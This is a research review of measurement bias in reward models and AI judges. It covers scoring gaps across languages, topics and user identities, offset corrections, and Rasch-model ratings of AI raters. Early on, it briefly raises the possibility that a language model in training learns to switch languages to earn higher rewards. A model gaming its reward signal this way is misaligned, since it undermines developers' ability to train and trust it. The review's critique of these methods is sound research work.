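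Pairwise accuracy can miss differences in how a reward model scores the same text across languages. In the Safety category, Skywork-LLaMA picked the better response 93 per cent of the time in English and 87 per cent in Ukrainian. But 23 per cent of the worse responses passed a common score threshold in English, compared with 67 per cent in Ukrainian. One prompt asks why free speech leads to hate speech, and the worse response accepts that premise. The model scored this response −4.51 in English and 3.57 in Ukrainian, although it ranked the better response higher in both languages.

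The simplest interpretation is a difference in intercepts, known as uniform differential item functioning (DIF). If every Ukrainian response's score shifts by the same amount, the shift cancels when two Ukrainian responses are compared, so it doesn't affect pairwise accuracy.

The shift could also be a prompt offset, since the prompt and response were both in Ukrainian. Zhou and colleagues warn that a language model in training might learn to switch languages to get higher rewards. That would require a reward model to score Ukrainian answers higher for the same prompt, which they didn't test.

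A constant shift can't be the whole explanation, because the scorers' accuracy in telling good responses from bad ones also varied between languages. Only one of the eight scorers averaged more than 90 per cent across languages and the two categories reported, although Zhou and colleagues describe accuracy as above 90. The others averaged between 80 and 89. In the Chat category, Skywork-LLaMA's accuracy fell from 99 per cent in English to 74 in Hebrew, and URM-LLaMA's fell from 97 to 56, which is close to guessing.

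### Bad answers gain and good answers lose

A test that uses only rejected responses can't distinguish a higher intercept from a flatter slope. A scorer that poorly separates good Hebrew answers from bad ones may give them all middling scores, which would raise the scores of bad answers and lower those of good ones.

Son, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *MM-Eval*, tested good and bad responses using reading comprehension exercises that people had translated into 122 languages, with 50 exercises per language. Each prompt asked for an example of such an exercise. The good response was a real exercise, and the bad response combined a passage, question and answer choices from different exercises, so they didn't fit together.

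The less training data a language had, the closer together the scores of good and bad responses were, for all three scorers whose distributions the researchers plotted, including Skywork-LLaMA. Bad responses scored higher than in better-resourced languages, and good ones scored lower. This pattern is non-uniform DIF, and it suggests that at least part of the generous scoring in the study by Zhou and colleagues arose because that study scored only rejected responses.

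Some errors were extreme. Prometheus 2, a model trained to judge, gave a good exercise 5 out of 5 in English but 1 in Malayalam, on the false grounds that the question had nothing to do with the passage. It gave a scrambled exercise 1 in English and 5 in Amharic.

Son and colleagues summarise the pattern with a language consistency index:

index = average over languages of (gap in this language / largest gap in any language),

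where the gap is the average score of good responses minus that of bad ones. The commercial judges scored near or above 0.8, while open judges and reward models struggled to exceed 0.6. The index ignores constant shifts, because they cancel in each gap. It therefore complements the comparison of acceptance rates. But it depends heavily on the largest gap, so with 122 languages and only 50 exercises in each, one unusually large gap would lower the score.

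### What model uncertainty explains

Language models usually perform worse in languages with less training data, so higher scores there are surprising. Zhou and colleagues suspected that reward models score text more generously when they are less certain what good text looks like. They measured uncertainty with the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is higher when the underlying language model finds the response less probable:

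NLL = −Σ log P(token | prompt and earlier tokens).

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a response is summed over all its tokens. With the four reward models pooled, languages with a higher average NLL had higher average scores (a Spearman correlation of 0.81). For the individual models, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.67, and the lowest, for URM-LLaMA, was not statistically significant.

The researchers then tried to predict scores from NLL alone, from language alone, and from both. They did this for each reward model in each category, making 16 sets of regressions. These four show the range of results:

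| Reward model and category | Variance explained by NLL | By language | By both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTRM-Qwen, Reasoning | 21.9% | 0.7% | 24.6% |
| URM-LLaMA, Safety | 11.5% | 2.4% | 12.4% |
| Skywork-LLaMA, Chat Hard | 1.4% | 16.5% | 20.5% |
| Skywork-Gemma, Chat | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Adding language to NLL improved the predictions significantly in every case but one of the 16, URM-LLaMA in Safety. Uncertainty as measured by NLL therefore doesn't account for the whole language effect.

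A third set of regressions compared responses within each language. If uncertainty itself raised scores, the slope of score on NLL should be positive in every language and category, but its direction varied by model and category. For URM-LLaMA, responses with a higher NLL scored significantly lower in all 23 languages in Chat Hard and significantly higher in all 23 in Safety. For BTRM-Qwen, they scored significantly higher in all 23 languages in Chat Hard.

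The responses have the same content in every language, so NLL differs across languages because of the language, while responses within a language also differ in content and length. A longer response usually has a higher total NLL, so the slope within a language may partly reflect whether a reward model favours longer answers in that category.

Length also complicates the comparison across languages. The total NLL is the number of tokens multiplied by the average NLL per token. For URM-LLaMA, the average was almost the same in Hebrew and English (34.0 and 33.5), but the total was 2.6 times as high in Hebrew, almost entirely because the model splits the Hebrew text into more tokens. Zhou and colleagues defend using the total, arguing that dividing by the number of tokens would hide the extra difficulty of unfamiliar languages. But the regressions can't distinguish an effect of uncertainty from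 a tendency to score texts higher when they contain more tokens.

The values also look wrong. Guessing at random among Llama 3.1's roughly 128,000 tokens would give an average of about 11.8 per token, and a working language model should do much better.

Other measures avoid these problems. For two of the judges, the researchers generated five judgments of each text and measured how much the judgments differed in meaning. Languages whose judgments differed more got higher average scores, with correlations of 0.68 for Qwen 2.5 and 0.65 for Llama 3.1. This is better evidence of a link between uncertainty and generous scores, though a correlation across 23 languages can't show which causes the other.

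A stronger test would compare each response with its own translations. The researcher would subtract the response's average and the language's average from both the score and the uncertainty, then check whether the remaining differences are correlated. Zhou and colleagues include the content of each response in their theoretical equation but not in these regressions.

### Correcting each language's average

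Zhou and colleagues also tested a simple repair. For each reward model and category, they calculated an offset for every language,

b(language) = average score in that language − average score in all languages,

and subtracted it from every score in that language. Using the original scores with a different threshold for each language would have the same effect. The repair reduced the gap in acceptance rates in every category:

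| Category | Gap before (percentage points) | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 33.8 | 13.5 |
| Chat Hard | 43.0 | 13.0 |
| Reasoning | 20.1 | 7.5 |
| Safety | 36.9 | 12.2 |
| Average | 33.4 | 11.6 |

The average reduction across the 16 combinations of model and category was 60.9 per cent. The researchers also report that the correction removed all the differences between the languages' average scores. Subtracting the averages makes them equal in any data, so this result is not evidence that the bias is constant within a language.

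An offset can't correct differences in spread. After the correction, individual scores had a standard deviation of 5.92 in English but 4.69 in Persian. Even with equal averages, a threshold well above or below the average would therefore accept different shares of the English and Persian texts. The narrower spread in Persian is consistent with a flatter slope.

A larger remaining problem is interaction between language and item, where a response scores unusually high in one language and unusually low in another, compared with other responses in those languages. Interaction made up 18.8 per cent of the variance in the corrected scores, ranging from 10.8 per cent for BTRM-Qwen to 25.3 per cent for Skywork-Gemma. Adjusting every score in a language by the same amount cannot remove it, because some scores would need to go up and others down. Part of it may be real differences in quality, because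 a translation error can improve or damage one response without affecting the others. Dhar and colleagues found similar item-by-item changes in translated benchmarks.

However, the remaining 11.6-point gap may not reflect a lasting difference between languages. With 100 responses per language and roughly normal scores, this much interaction would produce a gap of about 10 points between the highest and lowest of 23 languages, even if all had the same average and spread. Testing more items would show whether the gap shrinks.

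If a developer calculated the offsets from ordinary user conversations, the offsets would include impact, the real differences in response quality between languages. Translated texts avoid this, but the sample needs good responses as well as bad ones. If the scorer has a flatter slope in Hebrew, an offset based only on bad responses would lower the scores of good Hebrew responses even further. To apply the offsets, the system must also identify the language of each text, which is unreliable when a text mixes languages.

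### Judges that choose between languages

When judges directly compare an English answer with one in another language, most favour the English one. *Fairness or Fluency?* tested this with 11,478 multiple-choice questions in English and 14 other languages, including Swahili and Yoruba. Seven judges chose between a correct and an incorrect answer, one in English and the other in one of the 14 languages. The prompt told them not to consider language. For every judge except GPT-5.1, the researchers repeated each comparison with the answers in the opposite order.

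They measured the preference for English as

accuracy when the English answer is correct − accuracy when the other answer is correct.

Suppose a judge is right 90 per cent of the time when the correct answer is in English and 70 per cent when it is in French. The measure is the difference, 20 points. If each language has the correct answer equally often, the judge chooses the English answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for an unbiased judge.

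The judges usually favoured English answers when the question was in English. With questions in the other language, Aya Expanse still almost always favoured English, M-Prometheus almost always favoured the language of the question, and Prometheus 2 favoured different languages in different comparisons.

The judges were also more accurate in some languages than in others when both answers were in the same language. They did best in European languages, then Asian ones, and worst in Swahili and Yoruba, where two models did about as well as guessing in some tests. The gaps between languages were smaller in mathematics and engineering than in subjects such as psychology and business.

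The researchers then checked whether the judges were just choosing the answer with lower perplexity, meaning the text was more predictable to the model. Judges did tend to favour such answers, but the correlation was modest, at about −0.3 to −0.4. Language still helped to predict the choice after the researchers accounted for perplexity, especially for Yoruba. The perplexity figures are noisy, because GPT-4.1 had rewritten the answers in each judge's style and the researchers didn't check all the rewrites.

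This result and the seemingly contradictory finding that less probable text gets higher rewards could both be correct, because the two studies used different measures. Perplexity is an average per token, while Zhou and colleagues used a total, which also rises with the number of tokens.

### Why single ratings and direct comparisons can disagree

The two studies' results conflict even for Aya Expanse, which served as a judge in both. When it rated rejected responses one at a time, it scored Hindi higher than English in all four categories, by about half a point on average. In direct comparisons, it mostly favoured English answers. There are at least three possible explanations.

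The language of the question may affect the score separately from the language of the answer. Suppose a Hindi question adds 0.8 points to any answer's score, while writing the answer in Hindi subtracts 0.3. A Hindi answer to a Hindi question would then score 0.5 points higher than the English version of both. If the two answers were instead compared on the same question, the question's effect would cancel and the English answer would score 0.3 points higher.

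Second, a flatter slope can produce both results. Suppose a judge gives correct answers 5 and incorrect ones 1 in English, but 3.5 and 1.5 in Hindi. Incorrect Hindi answers then score half a point higher than incorrect English ones. But a correct English answer beats an incorrect Hindi one by 3.5 points, while a correct Hindi answer beats an incorrect English one by only 2.5. If the judge's choices include some random error, the judge will make more mistakes when the Hindi answer is correct, and so will choose English too often.

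The third possibility is that seeing two languages together changes how the judge decides. Kondapally and colleagues found a similar effect for dialects, where side-by-side presentation widened most of the gaps. A judge may mark down the Hindi answer in a comparison but not when rating it alone.

To decide between these explanations, researchers could ask the same judge to rate correct and incorrect answers in both languages, one at a time, after the same English question and with the same English instructions:

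| Explanation | Correct Hindi answers, compared with English | Incorrect Hindi answers, compared with English |
|---|---|---|
| Question language raises scores | lower | lower |
| Flatter slope in Hindi | lower | higher |
| Seeing both languages changes the decision | no lower | no lower |

The explanations could also be true together, and repeating the ratings with Hindi questions would then help to separate their effects. The existing evidence slightly favours a flatter slope, since Son and colleagues found that judges scored good responses lower and bad ones higher in lower-resource languages. But they used different judges and a much easier task.

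### How often verdicts agree across languages

A judge can give each language the same average score and still treat individual answers inconsistently, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) measured how well judgements agreed across languages. Five judges, instructed in English, assessed the same correct answers in up to 25 languages across five tasks, including mathematics, summarisation and translation.

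The researchers used Fleiss' kappa, which treats each language as a separate rater:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Fu and Liu report an average kappa of about 0.3, though their detailed results average 0.24 for correct-or-incorrect verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5. Agreement with the English verdicts tended to be higher for European languages and was sometimes close to zero for languages such as Telugu. Neither larger models nor multilingual training reliably helped, but asking the judge to explain its verdict did help in the tests with GPT-4o.

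These values make the judges look less consistent than they were. In one task, GPT-3.5 judged 97.7 per cent of the answers correct, yet its kappa was 0.14. With so many "correct" verdicts, those in two languages would match about 95.4 per cent of the time by chance, so this kappa corresponds to actual agreement of about 96 per cent. Fu and Liu used only correct answers, which makes this problem hard to avoid. A fairer test would include incorrect answers and repeat each judgment in the same language to measure how often the judge disagrees with itself.

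The language of the instructions can also change the scores. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) tested four judges in 27 languages, mostly on answers written by people. Translating the instructions into the language of the answer raised the average score that Gemma 3 gave by 0.83 points on a five-point scale and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. Gemma 3 had given unusually low scores with the basic English prompt, and other changes to the prompt also raised them, so much of the increase may have little to do with translation.

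This matters for the judges that Zhou and colleagues tested, because their instructions changed language along with the text. The reward models received no instructions, so their results don't have this problem. In the data from Mehrabi and colleagues, the choice of judge explained about seven times as much of the variation in scores as the prompting method did. Yet *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of 33 papers that used AI judges in languages other than English, found that most studies relied on a single judge.

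*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) reports low agreement across most prompt languages for every reward model it tested. One model built on Qwen was most consistent with Chinese prompts, while two built on Llama and Gemma leaned towards English. The researchers suspect that the mix of languages in the training data causes this.

Training may improve consistency. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) trained judges to give consistent verdicts on the same content in different languages. Agreement rose on nearly all tasks, and accuracy improved across several model families. The accuracy gain matters because a judge can also become consistent by making the same mistake in every language. A majority vote across languages, which requires no training, was less reliable and did much worse than the original judge on two tasks.

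## Comparisons across topics, occupations and user identities

Dialect conversions and translations keep an answer's content the same, but different groups of people rarely ask for the same content. A physicist and an economist will ask a chatbot different questions, and people of different ages or religions may too. Some studies therefore compare the scores of texts that differ in both content and group. Others keep the response fixed and change only the prompt's information about the user.

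### Abstracts from eight fields

Song and colleagues compared average scores for texts from eight academic fields, which they treat as occupational groups. For each field, they collected 2,000 papers from the arXiv archive, leaving out any paper listed under more than one field. Each prompt gave a paper's title and asked for an abstract, and the response was the paper's real abstract. Eight reward models scored all 16,000 prompt-response pairs.

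Song and colleagues argue that the usual alternative, swapping a word such as "he" for "she" in a prompt, unrealistically assumes that different groups ask the same questions and that users state their identity. A model can also pass a swap test by ignoring identity, even if it handles one group's typical questions badly. Experts have already written the abstracts, so the researchers also didn't need to pay for expert answers or use a language model's answers, which might be biased.

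Every reward model gave some fields higher average scores than others. In an analysis of variance, the F statistic, which compares the variation between fields with the variation within them, ranged from 70 to 518. It would be about 1 if the fields didn't differ. For every model, at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields differed significantly.

### Whether the gaps show bias

The researchers define a reward model as fair if groups with equally good texts get average scores within a small tolerance of each other. That is close to a test for uniform differential item functioning (DIF). But they assume that the abstracts are equally good in every field, reasoning that expert writing should get full marks for correctness and coherence. Correct, coherent abstracts can still differ in other ways. A mathematics abstract may be two sentences long, while one in economics may explain the question, the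 data and the result. If quality includes being informative to an outsider, a lower score for the mathematics abstract is at least partly impact, meaning a real difference in quality.

Prompt offsets are a further problem, because every abstract answers a different prompt. Averaging over 2,000 titles doesn't remove an offset that depends on the topic. With only one response per title, such an offset is indistinguishable from a penalty on the abstracts themselves.

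A better test would add a worse abstract for each title, perhaps one with a contradictory result, and compare the margins between good and bad abstracts. Experts could also rate the abstracts. Whatever their cause, the gaps matter to anyone who filters a mixed dataset with a single cutoff.

The similarities between models are also hard to interpret. Five models' averages for the eight fields correlated at 0.82 to 0.99 with those of Nemotron-4-340B, the top model on RewardBench. Song and colleagues suggest that similar training data gave the models the same bias, but the models would also agree if some fields' abstracts really were better answers. Eurus-RM-7B showed nearly the opposite pattern, with a correlation of −0.74. It and Nemotron can't both be measuring quality correctly, so at least one must have DIF or uneven offsets.

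### How large the gaps are

To compare models with different score scales, the researchers divided the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring fields by the model's average score. This measure has no fixed meaning because the zero point of reward model scores is usually arbitrary. If the fields' averages run from 2 to 3 and the overall average is 2.5, the normalised gap is 40 per cent. Adding 10 to every score reduces it to 8 per cent, and subtracting 3 instead makes it −200 per cent, although neither change affects any comparison between texts.

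The F statistics give a measure that doesn't depend on the zero point. With eight groups and 16,000 texts, the share of the variance in scores that field explains is

7F / (7F + 15,992).

| Reward model | Rank on RewardBench | F | Variance explained by field | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 2 | 70 | 3.0% | 9.8% |
| GRM-llama3-8B | 8 | 135 | 5.6% | 82.1% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 16 | 156 | 6.4% | 39.5% |
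| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 12 | 233 | 9.3% | −111.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 22 | 270 | 10.6% | 110.6% |
| Tulu-v2.5-13B | 19 | 385 | 14.4% | 262.9% |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 1 | 428 | 15.8% | 12.5% |
| Mistral-RM-for-RAFT | 23 | 518 | 18.5% | 87.5% |

Variation within fields is therefore much larger than variation between them. A typical field's average is about 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations from the overall average, depending on the model.

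The two measures rank the models differently. Song and colleagues conclude that the best reward models are also the fairest, because the top two on RewardBench have the smallest normalised gaps. But Nemotron, the best model, has the second-largest share of variance explained by field. The rank correlation between RewardBench rank and variance explained is only 0.45 across all eight models, but 0.93 without Nemotron. The claim may therefore hold for most of these models, but not for Nemotron.

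### Agreement with different groups of people

Real users' ratings provide another way to compare groups that ask different questions. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, used PRISM, a dataset of conversations between language models and more than 1,500 people around the world. The participants rated the models' responses and answered questions about themselves. For nine reward models, the researchers measured how often the model ranked two responses to a prompt in the same order as the user did. They then subtracted the lowest group's agreement rate from the highest group's:

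| Attribute | Gap in agreement, lowest and highest model (percentage points) | Models with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 and 16.1 | 8 of 9 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 and 11.1 | 4 of 9 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 and 8.4 | 9 of 9 |
| Location | 2.7 and 8.1 | 8 of 9 |
| Age | 1.0 and 5.4 | 8 of 9 |
| Gender | 0.8 and 5.6 | 4 of 9 |

Prompt offsets can't cause these gaps, because each comparison is between responses to the same prompt. But the gap between the highest and lowest groups tends to be larger when there are many groups or when some are small. One model's 10.1-point gap for religion was not statistically significant, while another's 5.3-point gap for location was. Each participant contributed many pairs of responses, but the significance tests appear to treat the pairs as independent, so the differences may be less certain than they look.

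Agreement can also differ between groups without any fault in the reward model. Suppose the better response is clear to everyone, but people in one group make more mistakes when rating. If their ratings are right 70 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent in another group, a perfect reward model will agree with them 10 percentage points less often. The groups also had different conversations, and some conversations may have produced responses that were harder to rank.

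### Answers written in a group's voice

Li and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to answer controversial questions as a member of each group, then scored the answers with reward models. Answers written as a non-religious person averaged −6.33, compared with −7.23 for a Buddhist. Those written as a White person averaged −5.47, compared with −6.33 for an Indigenous person. The researchers conclude that reward models favour some groups' perspectives.

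The groups answered the same questions, so per-question offsets in the scores should cancel, but the answers may have differed in quality because GPT-4o may imitate some groups poorly or fall back on stereotypes. The choice of role also seems to affect scores in ways unrelated to opinion. Answers written as a non-religious person scored lower on average than those written as a member of any age group, though "non-religious" was the highest-scoring religious category. Scores for answers written without any role would help show how much role-playing itself lowers scores.

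The researchers then tried a repair called FaRM, which trains a reward model to give these answers more equal scores:

loss = (1 − λ) × average of (r(x, a1) − r(x, a2))² + λ × ‖θ − θ0‖².

Here a1 and a2 are answers to the same question in two groups' voices, θ is the model's current weights, and θ0 is its original weights. A larger λ keeps the model closer to its original weights. If λ is zero, the model could minimise the loss by giving every response the same score.

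| | Gemma 2B, before and after | Llama 3.2 3B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap in agreement (percentage points) | 5.9 and 3.4 | 5.5 and 3.1 |
| Mean squared score difference | 0.534 and 0.078 | 2.671 and 0.447 |
| RewardBench Chat | 94.4 and 88.8 | 91.6 and 81.8 |
| RewardBench Chat Hard | 40.8 and 37.8 | 84.9 and 73.9 |
| RewardBench Safety | 49.9 and 45.4 | 92.7 and 87.5 |
| RewardBench Reasoning | 76.4 and 71.1 | 94.5 and 86.1 |

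The fall in squared differences is weak evidence that FaRM repaired the model. Multiplying every score by 0.4 would reduce these differences by 84 per cent, about as much as FaRM did, without changing any ranking. The smaller gap in agreement is better evidence because it depends only on rankings. But a model that guessed at random would agree equally often with every group, so some of this improvement may come from the loss of accuracy. The researchers also chose λ using the test data, so the results are probably better than they would be on new data.

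### The same answer for different users

Studies that keep the response fixed avoid comparing texts of different quality, but they change the prompt, which can add an offset to the scores. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 127 questions, one with no information about the user and six with a psychological profile, such as a distressed and vulnerable person. Three reward models scored the same GPT-4o answer after each version of a question.

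Adding the distressed profile raised ArmoRM's scores by 0.76 standard deviations and lowered Skywork's by 1.12 and DeBERTa's by 1.08. The data don't support Harry and colleagues' warning that training with ArmoRM would teach a language model to prioritise vulnerable users, while training with Skywork would do the opposite. Each shift may be an offset that changes every response's score equally, which doesn't change the best possible trained model. DeBERTa's scores also fell by almost the same amount (1.11) for a driven, assertive user, so its scores may fall whenever any profile is added.

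The researchers want language models to adapt their answers to the user's state, but they also want reward models to give the same answer the same score for every user. These goals can conflict because a generic answer is worse for a distressed person who needs reassurance, so a lower score could be correct.

### Why margins are more informative

Comparing two answers for each user solves the offset problem. Suppose one answer begins with reassurance and the other goes straight to the steps to take:

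| User described in the prompt | Reassuring answer | Direct answer | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No description | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| User A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| User B | 3 | 4 | −1 |

The reward model scores both answers lower for user A than for a user with no description, but it still prefers the same one, so A would get the same kind of answer. For user B, the scores are at least as high as with no description, but the preference is reversed. Someone comparing only raw scores would conclude that the model treats A worse, even though only B would get a different answer.

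*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, by researchers at Meta and elsewhere, contains data that separate the two effects. The researchers built pairs of prompts that differed only in a person's stated race (black or white) or gender, where this shouldn't affect the answer. A small language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and a newer Skywork reward model scored each answer under both prompts in the pair. The analysis included only answers without race or gender words that would need changing, so both scores were for identical text.

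The same answer scored 0.24 points higher on average under the white prompt than under the black one, and 0.24 points higher under the male prompt than under the female one. The gap also depended on which prompt the answer was originally written for:

| | Answers written for the white or male prompt | Answers written for the black or female prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Score under white prompt minus score under black prompt | 0.331 | 0.153 |
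| Score under male prompt minus score under female prompt | 0.379 | 0.088 |

If c is a constant preference for the white prompt and b is the bonus an answer gets under the prompt it was written for, then c + b = 0.331 and c − b = 0.153, which gives c = 0.24 and b = 0.09. For gender, b is 0.15.

When the reward model compares answers to the same prompt, the constant c cancels but b remains. The score of an answer written for the white prompt minus the score of one written for the black prompt is 0.18 points (2b) higher under the white prompt than under the black one. If the two answers were otherwise evenly matched, the Bradley-Terry probability of preferring the answer written for the white prompt would be about 52 per cent under the white prompt and 48 per cent under the black one.

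That difference is small, but reinforcement learning can increase it. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* reports that, before training, answers written for the two groups got nearly the same scores when the researchers swapped any race or gender words and compared the answers under the same prompt. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the scores differed more, and AI judges rated the answers as less even-handed. Penalising the gap between the two groups' average scores under the same prompt slowed this change but did not prevent it.

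### Identity stated in the answer

In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) instead put the identity in the response, adding "I am a woman." or a similar sentence to the start of an answer. Keeping the question the same rules out offsets. The added sentence describes the person giving advice, so the study doesn't test how a reward model treats different users.

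One reward model, built on Llama 2 7B and trained on legal advice from Reddit, scored answers containing "I am a woman." higher than the same answers without it 98.8 per cent of the time, and higher than the versions with "I am a man." about 90 per cent of the time. It also scored answers with "I am black." higher than those with "I am white." in about 79 per cent of comparisons. Reddit users may like personal answers, which could explain why the model scored a statement of identity higher than none. The comparison between "woman" and "man" is better evidence of bias, since both answers are equally personal.

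Kumar and colleagues also checked whether the added sentence could outweigh answer quality. Without it, the model chose the better answer 79 per cent of the time. Adding "I am a woman." only to the worse answer lowered this by 18 percentage points, and adding it only to the better answer raised it by 9.

The direction of the bias depended on the training data. Models trained on Anthropic's preference data, in which language models wrote the responses, generally scored answers higher when they did not state an identity, and tended to score "white" above "black". Before reward training, the models had different preferences, but these became similar after training on the Reddit data, which suggests that much of the bias came from that data.

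To reduce the effect of identity statements, the researchers added three copies of each training pair with randomly chosen statements, keeping the original preference label. The statements then had much less effect on accuracy, and overall accuracy barely fell. Training with statements about race also reduced the effect of statements about gender, though less than training with gender statements did. This method trains the reward model to ignore the identity statement when choosing between answers, without requiring different answers to get equal scores as FaRM does.

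### Unequal measurement and different preferences

A reward model's scores can also match one group's preferences less often than another's because the groups want different things. In the PRISM survey, Black participants gave more weight to creativity, diversity and personalisation than other participants did. Suppose 60 per cent of group A prefers an imaginative answer, while 60 per cent of group B prefers a cautious one. If group A supplies 80 per cent of the labels, the imaginative answer wins 56 per cent of comparisons, and the reward model learns to score it higher. Its scores then match the preferences of 60 per cent of group A but only 40 per cent of group B, even if it measures imagination and caution accurately.

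Correcting the score levels for group B wouldn't help, because the two answers would keep the same order. The developer would need to include the user's preference in the reward model's input, or decide openly whose preference to follow. If both groups preferred the same answer but the model scored it wrongly when it was written in group B's dialect, the developer would need to fix the measurement.

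The PRISM comparisons can't fully separate these cases, because participants rated answers in their own conversations. A better design would have both groups rate the same answers to the same prompts. Any gap in how often the reward model agreed with each group would then have to come from differences in their ratings. Asking people to rate some answers twice would show how much of the gap came from careless rating. If the gap appeared only in the groups' own conversations, the likely causes would be their topics, their writing styles, or how the reward model handles either.

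*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared reward models' scores for survey answers with the answers given by 60 American demographic groups. Elle converted the scores for all possible answers to a question into probabilities, which removes any offset shared by all of that question's answers. Seven reward models matched some groups' opinions better than others', and the order of the groups was fairly consistent across models (an average correlation of 0.67). The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education.

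This method measures differences in opinion, since the survey questions have no correct answers. A possible weakness is that if a reward model gives all the answers similar scores, its probabilities will be nearly equal, and it will match whichever group has the most evenly divided opinions.

Harry and colleagues found that a description of the user can change a reward model's scores. But Elle found no evidence that prompting a reward model to represent a group moved its opinions towards that group's, so the new scores may not be a better guide to what that user wants.

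Personalisation benchmarks require some sensitivity to the user. In *PersonaFeedback* (2025), a reward model is given a description of the user and must give a higher score to the answer that suits that user. *RMGAP* (2026) has 1,097 items that test whether reward models adjust to preferences expressed in the prompt. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares reward models trained with and without a summary of the user's history. All three compare chosen and rejected answers, so offsets don't affect the results.

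A reward model that ignored the user's identity would pass a test of equal treatment but fail these benchmarks. Researchers therefore need to decide in advance when identity should matter. The Meta study sorted its 2,582 prompt pairs by whether the answer should change. The answer should stay the same in 1,737 pairs, such as requests for cooking instructions, and change in 379, such as requests for notable female or male filmmakers. Either approach is reasonable in the other 466, such as requests for advice before a blind date. The researchers acknowledge that people could dispute these labels.

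Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, build a similar decision into training by separating attributes that should not influence a reward model from those that may. An educational chatbot, for example, could adapt its advice to a student's age but not gender. They limit how much the model's average probability of ranking the preferred answer higher can differ between groups. One version compares groups only among people who share the permitted attribute, such as age.

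Using these probabilities avoids the offset problem, but equal averages are not always the right target. If labelers agree more often in one group than in another, a strict limit on the difference between the groups' averages would make the model's estimate of agreement wrong for at least one group.

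## AI raters placed on a scale set by human raters

When groups write different texts, researchers usually match the texts on human quality ratings, but some raters are stricter than others. If a strict teacher marks most of one group's essays, that group will look weaker than it is. The many-facet Rasch model estimates each rater's strictness and removes it from the measure of quality. Researchers can then place AI judges on the same scale and check whether the judges are stricter with some groups than others.

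### The many-facet Rasch model

The psychometrician John Linacre introduced the model in 1989. It describes a rater's choice between two neighbouring ratings, such as 3 and 4 on a five-point scale:

ln(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ − δ − α − τ(k).

P(k) is the probability of rating k, and P(k − 1) is the probability of the rating just below it, so the left side is the log-odds of the higher of the two. The terms on the right are:

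- θ, the text score, which is higher for better texts
- δ, the item difficulty, or how hard it is to get a high rating on this point of the rubric
- α, the rater's severity
- τ(k), the threshold, or how hard it is to move up from rating k − 1 to rating k

With a text score of 1.5, a difficulty of 0.5, a severity of 0.4 and a threshold of 0.2, the log-odds of choosing 4 over 3 are 0.4, so a rater deciding between the two will choose 4 about 60 per cent of the time. A rater with a severity of zero would choose it 69 per cent of the time.

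If two raters rate the same text on the same item, subtracting one rater's equation from the other's leaves only the difference between their severities. That difference doesn't depend on which texts they share, but they must share some or be linked through other raters. Otherwise, there is no way to tell a strict rater from one who happened to get bad texts.

The basic model has no discrimination term, so it assumes that all raters distinguish good texts from bad ones equally well. It also assumes that each rater's severity is the same for every text. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) proposes a more flexible version and points out that constant severity may be unrealistic when raters are biased towards some of the people they rate.

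### Severity that changes with the group

Differential rater functioning needs one more term, β, for each combination of rater and group:

ln(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ − δ − α − β − τ(k).

A positive β means the rater is stricter with this group than with texts in general. If the rater in the example has a β of 0.4 for African American English (AAE), the log-odds fall from 0.4 to zero, and the chance of choosing 4 over 3 falls from 60 to 50 per cent. The odds ratio is exp(0.4), or 1.49, which means the odds of the higher rating are 1.49 times as high without the extra severity as with it. An odds ratio below 1 would mean the rater is more lenient with AAE.

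A rater's overall record can hide bias between groups. Engelhard (2008), in *Differential Rater Functioning*, describes Rater 108, who marked essays for a 1999 American exam in English literature. The usual checks showed nothing odd about this rater. But Rater 108 gave male students' essays an average of 5.33, when the model predicted 4.56, and female students' essays an average of 4.83, when it predicted 5.13. The difference in severity was statistically significant (z = 2.39).

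Rater 108 was one of 18 raters whom the analysis flagged for possible gender bias. In a large pool of raters, some will pass a cutoff of 2 by chance. Only 13 of the 23 female students got lower marks than the model predicted, so adding 0.3 to every female student's mark would overcorrect many of those marks. Engelhard advises caution about routine adjustments.

### Nine AI raters and hate speech

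*Rating the Raters*, by Sachdeva and Boudol, is the most complete application of the model to AI raters so far. It uses the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which 11,143 people rated 50,070 social media comments by answering ten questions about each one, covering matters such as respect, insult, violence and genocide. The text score measures how hateful a comment is, and a higher rating means a more hateful comment. A severe rater is therefore less likely than others to call a comment hateful.

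The researchers first fitted the model to the human ratings alone. They then fixed the comments' hatefulness scores and the item difficulties at the values from that fit, and estimated only the AI raters' severities and thresholds. The AI ratings therefore couldn't change the comments' hatefulness scores.

Nine language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated 70 comments that had each received more than 200 human ratings. All nine flagged hatefulness more readily than the median human rater. GPT-5.4 was the closest to human raters, with a severity of −0.18, and Llama 3.3 70B was the furthest, at below −1.1. Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers were more than three times those of a rater with a severity of zero.

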